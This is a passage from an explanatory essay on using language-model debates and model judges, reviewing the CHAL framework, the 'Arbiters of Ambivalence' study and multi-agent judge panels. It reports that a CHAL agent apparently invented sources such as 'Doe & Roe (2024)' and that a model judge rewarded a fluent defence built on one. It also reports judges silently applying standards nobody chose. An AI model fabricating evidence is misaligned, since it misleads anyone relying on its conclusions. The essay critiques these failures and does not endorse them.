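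Some of the evidence in the debates may not exist. The Empiricist's final belief, which Giovannelli and Kent present as an example of careful revision, contains 14 pieces of evidence, up from four at the start. Several come from sources such as "Doe & Roe (2024)" and "Doe & Smith (2024)". Doe and Roe are traditional legal names for unidentified people, so these look like placeholders that the model invented. Two of the three claims that survived the debate rest partly on such sources. In the tied exchange, the defender described in detail the methods of a brain-recording study with a similar citation, "Doe et al. (2024)", and the judge then gave the defender 0.8 for logic.

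The CHAL procedure has no step for looking up a source, so an opponent can question whether a study is reliable but can't check. Model judges also tend to overrate fluent arguments. The rest of the revision looks sensible. The agent withdrew two of its three original claims, recorded 21 objections instead of four, and lowered its thesis strength from 0.50 to 0.37. But anyone who wanted to use its conclusions would first have to find out which of the studies are real.

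The limitations that Giovannelli and Kent acknowledge are more practical. CHAL has only an adversarial mode, and they think agents that cooperate or have a moderator might sometimes analyse a question more deeply. They would also like more outlooks and better prompts. Weaker models may struggle to fill in the strict format of the belief graph. Debates also get more expensive as agents are added, because every agent challenges every other. A debate between two agents cost about $2 and had about 50 exchanges. With five agents and the same settings, it would have 500.

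### Judges whose standards nobody chose

Most debate systems do not tell the judge which values to apply. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (ACL 2025), Radharapu, Revel and colleagues studied what model judges do in that situation. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree or no answer is known, from moral dilemmas and political controversies to whether live music is more enjoyable than recordings. Where they had data on people's answers, they generally kept a question only if no more than 70% of people had chosen the same answer.

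They gave these questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model first answered directly and could say that the matter was debatable. It then judged short arguments for the two sides, written by another copy of itself, and could declare a tie. Finally, it judged three-round debates between two copies of itself and could again declare a tie.

The models were much less neutral as judges than when they answered directly. On controversial questions, the share of ties was 79 to 96 percentage points lower than the share of "debatable" answers when the models compared two short arguments, and 35 to 75 points lower when they judged debates. On moral dilemmas, it was 3 to 67 points lower after debates. But on ambiguous stories, where the models had to pick the likelier explanation of an event, two of the Llama models were more neutral after a debate than when they answered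 directly.

A judge that picks a winner is not necessarily biased, though. Someone can think the car ban is debatable and still notice that one side argued better in a particular debate. To establish bias, an evaluator has to show that the judge favours the same side even when the other side has the better arguments.

Radharapu and colleagues come closest to this when they vary the debaters. As judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever of the five models debated. These figures show that how often a judge declares a tie depends mostly on the judge. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that judges keep their initial stance regardless of the debaters, but tie rates alone cannot show this, because a judge could declare the same number of ties with every pair of debaters and still choose different winners.

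When the judges explained their decisions on moral dilemmas, they often reasoned like utilitarians and preferred to save more lives. On disputes in American politics, they appealed to constitutional precedent, and when scientific evidence was mixed, they tended to answer "no". Nobody had told them to adopt these standards. A judge like this might settle the debate about cars by adding up injuries and lost minutes, and the council would not know that the judge had applied a utilitarian standard.

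The study used models from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. Radharapu and colleagues also accept that neutrality is not always the right response to disagreement. For example, laws on alcohol differ around the world, and a developer may want its model to take the position that applies locally. People can also disagree about whether a question is open, such as whether Adam and Eve were historical figures.

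A council might appoint a panel of models to debate the verdict, hoping to avoid one judge's leanings. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a panel can be right more often than a majority vote among its members. But the proof assumes that the task has a correct answer and one true way of understanding it. The shopkeepers think the car ban is mainly about livelihoods and the cyclists think it is mainly about safety, so a panel that agreed on either description would already have taken a side.
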